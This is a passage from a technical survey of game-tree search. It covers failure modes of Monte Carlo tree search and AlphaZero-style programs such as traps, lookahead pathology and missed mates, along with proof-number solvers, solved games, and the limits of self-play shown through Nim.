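| Polynomial UCT | 25 | 2^16 |
| Polynomial UCT | 32 | 2^1024 |
| UCT | 16 | e^32 |
| UCT | 18 | exp(e^36/648) |

These figures are calculated from the formulas. Orseau and Munos's worked examples are larger, for instance 2^2048 for AlphaZero's rule at D = 20, but they do not match the formulas. The discrepancy shifts the depth at which the numbers become enormous by a few steps, but the growth is still doubly exponential.

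The 2007 proof also had a more serious error. When Coquelin and Munos applied the squaring inequality repeatedly, they added the exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, instead of 1 + 2 + 4 and so on. With the correct sum, their bound falls below 1 and proves nothing, because they started the squaring from a position with only two visits. Orseau and Munos fixed the proof with step 5, which first doubles the visits until there are enough for squaring to increase them.

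Polynomial UCT has the same bonus, apart from constants, as the corrected UCT of Shah and colleagues. A search with a bonus of this form can therefore be guaranteed to converge but still take double-exponential time in the worst case.

### How far the D-chain result reaches

A 24-step chain has only 25 endings, so a program could list them. The lower bound applies because the search keeps returning to the same endings. Orseau and Munos point out that in a deterministic problem a program could avoid the bound by refusing to visit a finished ending twice. They suggest an infinite tree, which has no endings to rule out, as a harder version. Breadth-first search, which examines all positions at one depth before going deeper, would reach depth 24 of a binary tree after about 34 million positions.

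*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) describes another method that takes at most (D + 1) · 2^D steps on this problem, or about 420 million for D = 24. The same paper shows that one misleading reward can slow an AlphaZero-style search. In its example, one of the two moves at the root gives a reward of α, and a reward of 1 lies at depth d below the other. The search must try the second move at least 2^(d−1) times while that move's average reward is still 0. With a uniform prior and an exploration constant of 2, this takes at least (α · 2^(d−1))² simulations. For α = 0.5 and d = 21, that is about 275 billion, compared with at most about 4 million steps for breadth-first search.

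Neither problem has an opponent. The D-chain would appear in a two-player game if the losing side had only one legal reply at every step, as in a long series of checks. If the attacker also did fairly well by stopping the series early, the search could overlook the forced win, and the defender's program could allow it. But the defender usually has a choice of replies. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) observe in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that a winning strategy then needs an answer to every defence, so it contains exponentially many winning endings. Such a game therefore cannot have a single winning ending hidden among worse ones.

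An opponent slows the search in a different way, by switching to another position whenever the search finds the right answer in one. In the artificial trees of Ramanujan and colleagues, where the player had to find a critical move at depth d, this continued until the search had solved about 2^(d/2) positions. The time grew roughly as 2.37^(d/2). At depth 20 this factor is about 5,600, while the tree has about a million positions at that depth. UCT was far faster than exhaustive search in these trees, but its running time still rose exponentially with depth. When a single player makes all the choices, the search can settle on one good line, and its running time depends on the number of critical moves rather than their depth.

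### Traps in chess

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real games contain short forced losses. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) looked for them in chess. They call a position a level-k trap if a player has just moved into it by mistake and the opponent can now force a win within k plies, where a ply is one move by one side. In a level-3 trap, for example, the opponent can make a move and then win on the next one, whatever the player replies.

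One study examined the positions after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies in 200 games between chess grandmasters. At ply 47, the player to move could step into a trap of level 5 or less in roughly 12% of the games. In 200 computer-generated games with a third of the moves chosen at random, the figure was as high as 15%. Such traps are rare in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game seldom ends abruptly.

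The next test was whether UCT, without a neural network, could recognise a trap. Ramanujan and colleagues gave it about as many positions to examine as minimax needs to prove the loss, and compared its value for the losing move with its value for the move it liked best. They report these values for one board at each level:

| Trap level | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the losing move | True value of the losing move |
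|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −1 |

UCT ranked the losing move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was 0.01 or less, so a little noise could reverse the ranking.

Ramanujan and colleagues tested whether UCT had missed the trap because the losing move looked unpromising and so received too little search. They started the search inside the trap, so that every simulation began there. At level 3, the value fell quickly towards −1. At level 5, the value was still above −0.15 after UCT had examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. At level 7, UCT found the forced win in some runs, after about five times as much effort as minimax required, and missed it in others.

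In the level-5 trap, UCT spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five plies deep, and in the level-7 trap it spent nearly 95% on positions more than seven plies deep. Minimax would not have searched those positions, because the game was already decided.

Better evaluation of positions did not remove the weakness. In their other paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the random playouts with GNU Chess's hand-written evaluation function. Even with 50,000 iterations per move, this version played only about as well as a two-ply minimax search with the same function. They also looked for "soft traps", in which the opponent can force a large advantage rather than a win. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where eight-ply and two-ply minimax searches gave the best move significantly different values.

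These experiments predate AlphaZero, so they are poor evidence of how well MCTS programs play chess today. They remain useful because the measurement inside the trap isolates averaging as a cause of missed losses. Even when the search was confined to the lost position, the average came out close to even.

### When more search makes decisions worse

Searching for longer, the usual response to a missed trap, can lead to worse decisions, a phenomenon known as lookahead pathology. Researchers saw it in minimax search in the 1980s, and Nguyen and Ramanujan later found games in which it also occurs in UCT.

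In their artificial games, every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a winning position has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1, every move but one loses.

Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, and give the program a perfect evaluation of every position. The correct move leads to a won position and the other to a lost one, so looking one ply ahead is enough. Now suppose the program searches deeper, spreads its simulations evenly and averages what it finds. The shares of won positions at each depth are:

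| Plies below the root | After the correct move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 points |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.8 points |

The difference between the average values of the tree's two halves shrinks by half with every ply, because the mistakes available to both players make the two sides look alike. Most positions in an evenly grown tree are near its deepest level, so the averages converge as the tree grows. Minimax with the same perfect evaluations would choose correctly at any depth.

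Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT behaves this way at a critical rate of 1 if its exploration constant is large enough. For a search of 1,000 positions, the constant must be about 8,500, which is impractical. But in their experiments the pathology appeared at much lower values. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and drew the evaluations from the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions. They then increased the search from 10 iterations to 100,000. At a critical rate of 1, accuracy declined for every exploration constant and branching factor they tried. At 0.9 it declined mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored heavily, and at 0.5 the effect almost vanished.

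Chess positions often fall in the dangerous range. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to estimate the critical rate of tens of thousands of positions, and about 40–50% had a rate above 0.9. Later in the game, most positions had a rate above 0.9 or below 0.1. A real game passes through both kinds of position, whereas the rate is constant in the artificial games. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs in real games.

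With the same imperfect evaluations, minimax also got worse with depth in games with a critical rate of 0.7 or more. UCT differs in that averaging alone can produce this effect, even when every evaluation is correct.

### More exploration and its costs

The D-chain suggests that UCT explores too little, but the pathology result suggests that exploring too much is also harmful. Coquelin and Munos proposed two safer rules to address too little exploration. One multiplies the exploration bonus by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of moves remaining. The other, Flat-UCB, computes an optimistic estimate for every ending and passes the highest one up the tree instead of averaging over different endings.

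With high probability, both rules have a worst-case loss that is exponential in depth rather than doubly exponential, but they search more slowly in easy cases. If one half of a tree contains only zeros and the other only ones, UCT soon samples mostly the ones, while the rule with the enlarged bonus samples both halves almost equally for a time exponential in the depth. Coquelin and Munos describe this rule as "less optimistic than regular UCT but safer in a worst-case scenario".

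### Learned priors and a missed mate in five

AlphaZero-style programs also rely on the network's prior. The D-chain proof assumes a uniform prior, and a good prior can eliminate the delay. Suppose the network gives each continuation a probability of 0.99 and the exploration constant is 4. If unfinished lines count as 0, the bonus for continuing is larger than the bonus for stopping until continuing has had about 98 visits. The search would reach the end of a 24-step chain in about 24 simulations. A prior that favoured stopping would make the search take longer than it does with a uniform prior.

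*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes how PUCT began as a heuristic departure from the rule behind UCT, and how later work showed that it fits a framework called regularised policy optimisation. This framework optimises a policy for high value, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, here the network's prior. This helps explain why PUCT works well with a good network, but it does not limit the damage when the network gives an important move too low a prior.

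*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) examines such oversights in Leela Chess Zero. In one position, White could force mate in two moves with a queen sacrifice. The network gave the sacrifice a probability of only 16% and another move 61%, but the search still found the mate after 15 nodes.

The second position came from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White had a forced mate in five, but Leela had not found it after exploring more than a million nodes. Its network gave the winning first move a probability of 16.5%, the second highest, and gave a check on another square 35.9%. It put White's chance of winning at about 64% after either move. Zhou and Riis note that a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

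The prior for the first move probably doesn't fully explain why the search missed the mate. Under the PUCT formula with an exploration constant of 2.5, a move with a prior of 16.5% receives at least about 200 of the first million visits, however low its value, because until then its exploration bonus exceeds the largest possible difference in value. The search must therefore have visited the right first move without finding the mate that follows. In a mate in five, White must still find four more moves against every defence, and the priors or averaged values can misdirect the search at any of them.

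The forced win that Leela missed for White is also a forced loss for Black, so a program playing Black with the same network and search could have entered this position without seeing the danger. A single position and a network from around 2021 don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a strong network searching a million nodes can miss a short forced mate.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared a standard AlphaZero-style program with exact solvers on two smaller games, including Chomp, in which players take turns removing blocks from a rectangular grid. The program fell far short of consistently exact play in both games. An extra training signal brought it substantially closer, especially in Chomp. This suggests that the ordinary signal from search and self-play was part of the problem.

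With any of these selection rules, the average can be high whether the search has found the best replies or has not reached them yet. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) discusses searches that remove this ambiguity by marking positions as solved once their outcome is certain.

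## Tree search that proves wins and losses

The searches in the previous section went wrong because they averaged proven losses with uncertain estimates. The most direct fix is to store the two separately. When a search reaches the end of a game, the result is certain, and it sometimes proves the value of earlier positions too.

### MCTS-Solver

Winands, Björnsson and Saito, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver*, add this bookkeeping to MCTS. Each position keeps its average, but it can also carry a mark for a proven win or a proven loss. The marks start at finished games and move up the tree by two rules:

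- A position is a proven win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent.
- A position is a proven loss for the player to move if every legal move leads to a proven win for the opponent.

If neither rule applies, the search updates the average as usual.

Suppose a program is considering move A, and the opponent can answer with x, y or z. The program usually does well after y or z. After x it has two moves, p and q, and both let the opponent win at once. The search has run 11 simulations through A, and the program won 8 of them (2 of 3 after x, 3 of 4 after y and 3 of 4 after z). The next two simulations go as follows:

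1. The 12th simulation follows x and p and finds the opponent's winning move, so p is a proven mistake. Since q is still unproven, the search backs up an ordinary loss. The record of A is now 8 wins in 12, or 67%.
2. The 13th simulation follows x again. The search no longer selects p, so it tries q and finds the opponent's other winning move. Every move after x now loses, so the position after x is a proven loss for the program. The opponent needs only one such reply, so A is a proven loss as well.

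A plain search with the same 13 simulations would give A a win rate of 62%.

Winands and colleagues found the same conflict in Lines of Action, a board game in which a player wins by connecting all of their pieces. In one position, plain MCTS searched for five seconds and chose a move that had won 67.2% of its simulations but lost by force in eight plies. Another move, with a win rate of 48.2%, won by force in seven plies. Plain MCTS chose the winning move when it had 60 seconds. MCTS-Solver proved the win in less than one second, and an alpha-beta search was equally quick.

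In 1,000 games at five seconds per move, MCTS-Solver scored 65% against plain MCTS. It also did better than plain MCTS against MIA, a leading alpha-beta program for the game. Out of 1,000 games, MCTS-Solver scored 692 against the weakest of three MIA versions, and plain MCTS scored 585.5. Against the strongest version, their scores out of 1,000 were 115.5 and 69.5.

Designers must also decide whether proven losses should still count in the average of the position above. Suppose one position has two losing moves and a third worth 0.4, while another has moves worth 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4. If the search ignores the losing moves, the averages are 0.40 and 0.37, so the first position looks better even though it depends on a single uncertain estimate. As a compromise, Winands and colleagues never let the UCT formula select a proven loss, but in positions with fewer than 50 visits, the semi-random simulation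 moves can still reach one, and the loss then counts.

The marks can only start from finished games that the search reaches inside its tree. Early in a long game, the search may not reach any, so the program chooses its move from averages as before.

### Shallow exhaustive searches inside MCTS

In the example above, the 12th simulation proved that p loses but left q for later. A quick exhaustive search of q would have settled the matter immediately. Baier and Winands, in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids*, tested minimax searches of a few plies in three parts of MCTS:

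- In the simulations, minimax chooses each move if it finds a forced win or can avoid a forced loss. Otherwise the move is random.
- During selection, minimax examines a position once it has reached a set number of visits.
- During backup, minimax examines the remaining moves whenever the search has proved that one move loses, as with q.

These searches use no evaluation function, so they can detect only finished games. The second and third methods can add proven results to the tree, while the first only changes the simulation results that are averaged.

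Baier and Winands tuned each method for four games and played it against MCTS-Solver at one second per move. Catch the Lion is a simplified form of shogi on a 3×4 board, and Breakthrough is a race to the opponent's home row. The win rates were:

| Game | Average number of legal moves | Minimax in simulations | Minimax in selection | Minimax in backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch the Lion | 9.2 | 94.8% | 76.8% | 73.1% |
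| Breakthrough (6×6) | 15.5 | 30.8% | 67.3% | 60.6% |
| Connect-4 | 6.4 | 72.1% | 53.6% | 49.9% |
| Othello | 8.1 | 43.7% | 50.8% | 49.2% |

The table orders the games by how many traps they contain, and the gains in the last two columns follow the same order. Othello has almost no traps until the board is nearly full, and neither method made a significant difference in that game.

Minimax in the simulations did badly in Breakthrough because it was slow. Even a one-ply search cut the number of simulations per second to about 16% of the baseline. When given an equal number of simulations instead of equal time, the method won 67.6% of its games.

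Speed does not explain everything, because in Connect-4 a player using one-ply searches in its simulations won only 36.3% of games even with equal numbers of simulations. Baier and Winands suspect that sharper play can bias the average. In their example, a player has four moves, one of which wins by force. Each of the others allows three replies, one of which wins for the opponent. The position is a win, and random simulations end in a win 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75% of the time. With a one-ply search, the opponent always finds the winning reply but the player still chooses the first move at random, so only 25% of simulations end in a win, which is a worse estimate even though the play is more skilful.

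*MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations (Extended Abstract)* adds evaluation functions to this approach. Its strongest hybrid uses minimax to set the priors of new positions. These priors guide the search but do not prove wins or losses.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, let the user write the exact check as a logical formula. In their version of Pac-Man, a logic solver keeps the search away from moves that allow a ghost to catch Pac-Man, whenever a safer move exists. This program matched or beat human players on a grid with about 10²³ states, while plain MCTS did much worse. It still could not guarantee survival, because several ghosts can sometimes corner Pac-Man whatever it does.

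### Proof-number search

MCTS-Solver is designed for playing, and its proofs are a by-product. It is an inefficient way to solve whole games. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) points out that MCTS-Solver revisits the same positions many times and has to keep a large tree in memory. Proof-number search, which Victor Allis and colleagues published in 1994, is designed to find proofs directly.

A proof that the first player wins is itself a tree. Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, in *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, define it as a part of the game tree that contains at least one move wherever the first player is to move, every legal move wherever the opponent is to move, and only wins at the ends. Proof-number search looks for the proof that seems to need the least further work. It gives each position two numbers:

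- The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out as wins to prove a win here.
- The disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out as losses to prove that the first player cannot win here.

An unexamined position starts with 1 for both. A won position has a proof number of 0 and a disproof number of ∞, and a lost position has the reverse. The other numbers follow from the positions one move further on:

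| Player to move | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| First player | smallest among the moves | sum over the moves |
| Opponent | sum over the moves | smallest among the moves |

The sums are there because a player has to cover every choice the other side can make.

Suppose the first player can choose A or B. After A, the opponent has three replies, all unexamined. After B, the opponent has two, of which B1 is already a proven win for the first player and B2 is unexamined. Proving A would take three more wins, while proving B would take one. The search therefore goes to B and examines B2. The table gives the proof number and then the disproof number of each position:

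| Position | Before examining B2 | If B2 is a win | If B2 is a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| After B | 1, 1 | 0, ∞ | ∞, 0 |
| Start | 1, 2 | 0, ∞ | 3, 1 |

If B2 is a win, the proof is complete and the search does not need to examine A. If B2 is a loss, B cannot complete the proof, so the search turns to A. If B2 is neither, the search adds the moves that follow it and recalculates the numbers.

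This rule favours lines in which the opponent has few replies, even if those lines are very long. Shogi checkmate solvers based on these numbers have found mates that take more than a thousand moves, according to Kishimoto and colleagues. A later version, depth-first proof-number search, saves work by staying with one move until another has a lower proof number. If the first player's moves have proof numbers 15, 6, 5, 2 and 8, the search can stay below the fourth move until that move's proof number exceeds 5.

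Proof numbers can also help a program play better when it doesn't need to prove a win or loss. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) adds them to MCTS, and the combination beat plain MCTS in every game tested, with a win rate of up to 96.2% in Lines of Action.

### Weakly and strongly solved games

When such a proof covers the opening position, it solves the game. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) gives the three usual grades:

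- A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the opening position.
- It is weakly solved if we also know a strategy that achieves this result from the opening position.
- It is strongly solved if we know an optimal strategy from every legal position.

Usage of "weakly solved" varies a little. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), for example, calls a game weakly solved once the value of the opening position is known. It lists checkers (2007) and Othello (2023) as such games.

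A weak solution covers every mistake the opponent can make, but it doesn't have to cover positions that arise only from the program's own mistakes. Similarly, a correct protocol must handle every pattern of lost messages, but only in states reachable under its own rules.

Strong solutions are feasible for some well-known games. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) covers the standard board, which has seven columns and six rows. A board of the same size with six columns and seven rows has about 1.5 trillion positions. A strong solution can also be a program that computes moves as needed instead of a stored table. *Collapsi is strongly solved* (2025) describes an alpha-beta program that finds a perfect move in any position of Collapsi, a small card game, in about 0.4 milliseconds. The program worked out the result of all 15,765,750 possible deals in 92 minutes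 on 20 processor cores.

A program can play a game superbly long before anyone solves the game. The checkers program Chinook was arguably superhuman by 1996, but the proof that checkers is a draw took about ten more years.

### Neural networks as guides for solvers

A neural network can help a solver decide which position to examine next. A bad guess makes the search take longer, but the guess is never part of the proof.

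In *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023), Wu, Guei and colleagues used an AlphaZero-style network to solve openings of 7×7 Killall-Go, a variant of Go in which Black starts with two stones and has to kill every white stone to win. An ordinary AlphaZero network is an imperfect guide for a solver. It estimates the chance of winning, so it doesn't distinguish between two winning moves even if one needs a far larger proof. It was also trained on games between strong players, but a proof has to cover the loser's bad moves too.

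Wu and colleagues therefore used a Proof Cost Network, which predicts the logarithm of the number of positions needed to solve a position. The solver works as follows:

1. A manager program runs an MCTS from the opening and asks the network for the cost of each new position.
2. If the cost is below a threshold, the manager gives the position to a worker program. Otherwise it searches further itself.
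3. The worker tries to solve the position within a limit and returns a win, a loss or "unknown".
4. The manager adds wins and losses to its proof. It expands the unknown positions and continues.
5. Meanwhile, a trainer runs self-play games from positions the manager has recently selected, and updates the network about every two minutes.

They tested the solver on 16 openings of three moves each, with and without the training in step 5. Both versions used nine graphics processors.

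| | Positions visited | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 62.1 billion | 11.8 days |
| Network updated during the search | 13.5 billion | 2.8 days |

The updates helped most on hard openings and made the solver slower on two of the easy ones. In one position from a hard opening, the fixed network gave one move a probability of 0.416 and another 0.133. The solver made 1.48 billion visits to the first move and 36 million to the second. With updates, it found that the second move was easier to prove and needed 136 million visits for the whole position, compared with 1.63 billion without them. The poor prior had made the search 12 times larger, but both versions reached a correct proof.

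These are weak solutions of separate openings. The whole game remained unsolved, although many experts believe White wins. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) still describes this solver as the state of the art for 7×7 Killall-Go.

Much simpler models can also help. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) describes Sanko, a solver for ordinary Go on small boards. Sanko uses depth-first proof-number search, with initial proof and disproof numbers set by a model with only 14 features. On the paper's test positions, the model reduced the work by a factor of 4.7 compared with equal starting numbers. Changing the model's weights would affect the solver's speed but not its results.

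### When a stored proof is safe to reuse

Sanko saves the most work by reusing proofs, but positional superko makes this difficult. The rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board, so the legal moves depend on how the game reached the present position. The same position may be won after one sequence of moves and lost after another, so a solver that recorded only that a position was won could produce a false proof.

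Kharma and Schintke proved conditions under which a stored win remains valid after a different history. The main ones are that the winner's moves in the proof never recreate a board from the new history, and that the opponent gains no move that the old history had ruled out. The proof still holds if the new history takes moves away from the opponent, because the winner no longer needs the replies to those moves. Without this reuse of stored wins, the 3×7 board took 664 billion search steps instead of 112 million.

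The same asymmetry determines which moves a solver can skip. If it skips some of the winner's options, it may miss a proof, but any proof it finds is still valid. It can never safely skip an opponent's move just because the move looks bad. Sanko skips winner's moves that almost never help, such as a player filling in their own safe space. On the 1×12 board, one such move was necessary, so the solver had to run again without skipping.

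Some of the results on one machine with 192 threads were:

| Board | Black's winning margin | Search steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×5 | 20 | 42 million | 11 seconds |
| 5×5 | 25 | 2.0 billion | 77 seconds |
| 4×7 | 12 | 82 billion | 55 minutes |
| 5×6 | 4 | 1.55 trillion | 18.7 hours |

The figures for 4×7 and 5×6 are totals for two proofs, one that Black can win by at least this margin and one that White can prevent a larger margin. On the other two boards, Black wins every point, so no larger margin is possible. Sanko solved 5×5 in 16 minutes with six threads. The previous best solver for these rules took 5.25 hours with six processes, though on a laptop.

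A proof applies only to the exact rules the solver uses. Under an older, simpler repetition rule, Black wins all 28 points on the 4×7 board, but under superko the margin is 12. The difference comes from what happens at the very end of a game, such as whether a pass lifts a ban on recapturing.

The solver also has to be correct. Sanko does not produce a certificate that a separate program could check, so confidence in its results depends on the mathematical arguments and testing. Kharma and Schintke compared it with simpler solvers on tens of thousands of positions and found no mismatches. They also published the code and the commands for every run.

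### The cost of answering every reply

A proof can't be made small even with a perfect guide, one that always picks the winner's best move. If every position has 20 legal moves, the solver can ignore the winner's other 19 moves at each turn, but it still has to prove a win against all 20 of the loser's moves.

| Moves the winner needs | Lines of play in the full tree | Lines of play in the proof |
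|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.2 million | 400 |
| 5 | 512 billion | 160,000 |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 512 billion |

With b replies at each turn and a win in k moves, the proof has b^(k−1) lines instead of b^(2k−1). Perfect guidance roughly halves the exponent, but the number of lines still grows exponentially with k.

Solvers can do less work when one answer covers many of the opponent's replies. Reusing stored proofs has this effect, as do the "relevance zones" in the Killall-Go solver. A relevance zone is the part of the board a proof depends on, so opponent moves outside it need no separate answer. How much work this saves depends on the game.

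In Sanko's results, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. At that rate, the learned model's 4.7-fold saving allows one or two extra points for the same work. Kharma and Schintke expect a stronger model could save much more. They estimate that the 6×6 board would need at least 10¹⁴ search steps, or about 50 days on their machine. The largest boards they solved have 30 points, whereas AlphaGo Zero plays on a board with 361.

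## Which positions self-play teaches a policy to handle

A solver must answer every reply the losing side could make, but a self-play program learns only from games against itself. Its skill in a position therefore depends on how often those games reach that position and on how the program plays both sides from there.

The value network's output therefore estimates the average result between copies of the program, not the result of best play. Suppose Black's position is lost, but White's copy finds the winning reply in only 10% of games and loses the rest. Black's average result is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a perfectly trained value network would output 0.8 for a position whose worst-case value is −1.

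*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* measures how common this is. When its AlphaZero-style program played Connect Four against itself, an exact solver classified 814 positions as lost for the player to move. That player still won from 117 of them (14%). Used as training data, those games would label lost positions as wins.

Some positions hardly ever appear in self-play. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out that every AlphaZero game starts from the empty board. If reaching a position takes three moves, and the copies choose each of them 1% of the time, the position comes up in about one game in a million. Programs add random noise to the priors at the root during training, which increases variety, but a position that needs several unlikely moves in a row remains rare.

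One remedy is to start games from positions other than the usual opening position. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, starts some games after a few random moves or from slightly altered positions from past games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes Go-Exploit, which draws its starting positions at random from an archive of positions from earlier games or search trees. Go-Exploit learned from fewer samples than AlphaZero and played better in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. However, its archive can contain only positions that the program's own games or searches have reached.

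### The positions a guarantee depends on

A guarantee, like a weak solution, depends only on what the policy does in the positions it can reach against an adversary that may play any legal move.

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) gives a small example from Nim, where players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap and whoever takes the last counter wins. From a single heap of three, a policy that takes all three wins at once. Legal play could also reduce the heap to two and then to one, with the same player to move again, but this policy never reaches that position. The guarantee therefore holds even if the policy specifies no move for a heap of one.

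Self-play trains a policy mostly on positions reached by moves that both copies of the policy tend to choose, so it gives the policy little practice with positions that follow an unusual move by the adversary, even though the worst-case guarantee depends on them. The positions that matter also change with the policy. If training changes a single move, the adversary may be able to reach positions that did not matter before.

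### When self-play approaches worst-case play

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium strategy is optimal in the worst case. Let V be the first player's expected return at the equilibrium. The second player can't push that return below V by switching strategies, because the second player would then gain from the switch. So V is the worst-case value of the first player's strategy. No other strategy has a higher worst-case value, because none earns more than V against the second player's equilibrium strategy.

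If self-play reached an exact equilibrium, the policy's exploitability would be zero. But in an equilibrium, no alternative strategy can do better, including strategies that use moves that never appear in training. A self-play program can stop improving once it finds nothing better among the moves it has tried. Approximation makes this worse, because an opponent who can steer the game to a rarely visited position can exploit an error there every time.

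Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that a fixed set of recorded games is not enough to learn an equilibrium if it covers only the equilibrium strategies. The records must also cover what happens when one side departs from its equilibrium strategy and the other does not. For instance, if the records show a draw whenever move A meets reply x, and never include reply y, they are equally consistent with a game in which y refutes A and one in which y is a blunder.

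### Cycling, fictitious play and populations

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but the program gets no closer to an equilibrium.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new version is a best response to the average of all earlier versions. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategy approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, the first version plays rock, and ties leave the current choice unchanged, exploitability develops as follows:

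| Versions so far | Latest version | Average of all versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

The worst-case guarantee applies to the average of the policy's versions. The latest version always plays the same move, so an opponent who knows that move can always beat it.

Population training keeps a collection of policies and repeats three steps:

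1. Play the policies against one another and find an equilibrium mixture of them.
2. Train a new policy to beat that mixture.
3. Add the new policy to the collection.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium mixture then plays each move a third of the time and nothing beats it, so the process stops. If an exact best response gains nothing, the mixture is an equilibrium of the whole game. In a large game, however, the best response is itself trained, so failing to beat the mixture may only mean that training did not find a weakness that exists.

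Go, chess and Nim don't require mixed strategies, because both players see the whole position and some deterministic policy is optimal. A learner can still cycle between strategies. Once it reliably beats an opening, its copies stop playing that opening, so the opening disappears from the training data and the network may stop playing the right reply. Training against older versions of the policy helps keep such replies in the data.

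### Nim and the nim-sum

Nim makes it possible to check a learned policy exactly, because a simple formula identifies every winning move. To find the nim-sum of a position, write the heap sizes in binary and mark each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
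| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move can force a win unless the nim-sum is zero. If it is zero, every move makes it nonzero, because a move changes only one heap. If it is nonzero, some move makes it zero. A player who always leaves a nim-sum of zero eventually empties the board by taking the last counter. Here the nim-sum is 9, and the only winning move is to remove the heap of 9.

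After that move, the remaining four heaps allow 384 positions, of which 336 have a nonzero nim-sum. A first player who follows the formula therefore needs to know the correct move in at most 337 of the game's 3,840 positions, the opening and those 336.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a player a "champion" if it gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, and an "expert" if it plays correctly in every legal position. The two levels correspond closely to weak and strong solutions of a game.

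One example is a Nim position with one heap of 2 counters and many heaps of 1, say 100. The winning first move takes both counters from the heap of 2. After that, every move removes a single counter, so neither player has a real choice and the first player wins. A policy that moves first can therefore always win from this position by memorising only the first move.

An expert must also handle positions in which the heap of 2 remains but some of the single-counter heaps are gone. The right move is to take both counters from the heap of 2 if the number of remaining single-counter heaps is even, and one counter from it if the number is odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such positions, and miscounting by one heap gives the wrong move. But the first player only faces them after opening with a mistake.

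### Training AlphaZero on Nim

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps, with heap sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The program ran 50, 60 or 100 simulations per move, depending on the board. Its network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward.

Progress towards champion level was measured with Elo ratings, calculated from games against earlier versions of the program. The rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stagnated after about 420 training iterations. These ratings can't show that the program would beat every opponent, because all the opponents came from the same training run.

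For the expert level, they compared the network's outputs with the nim-sum. With five heaps, the policy network chose winning moves far more often than random choice would. With seven, it was almost indistinguishable from random. The value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones also fell:

| Heaps | Positions | Share that are wins for the player to move | Value network's accuracy | Training visits per position (estimate) |
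|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% | 130 |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | over 60% | 14 |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | about 50% | 1 |

The third column follows from the nim-sum. The last assumes 500 iterations of 100 games each, with games as long as random ones.

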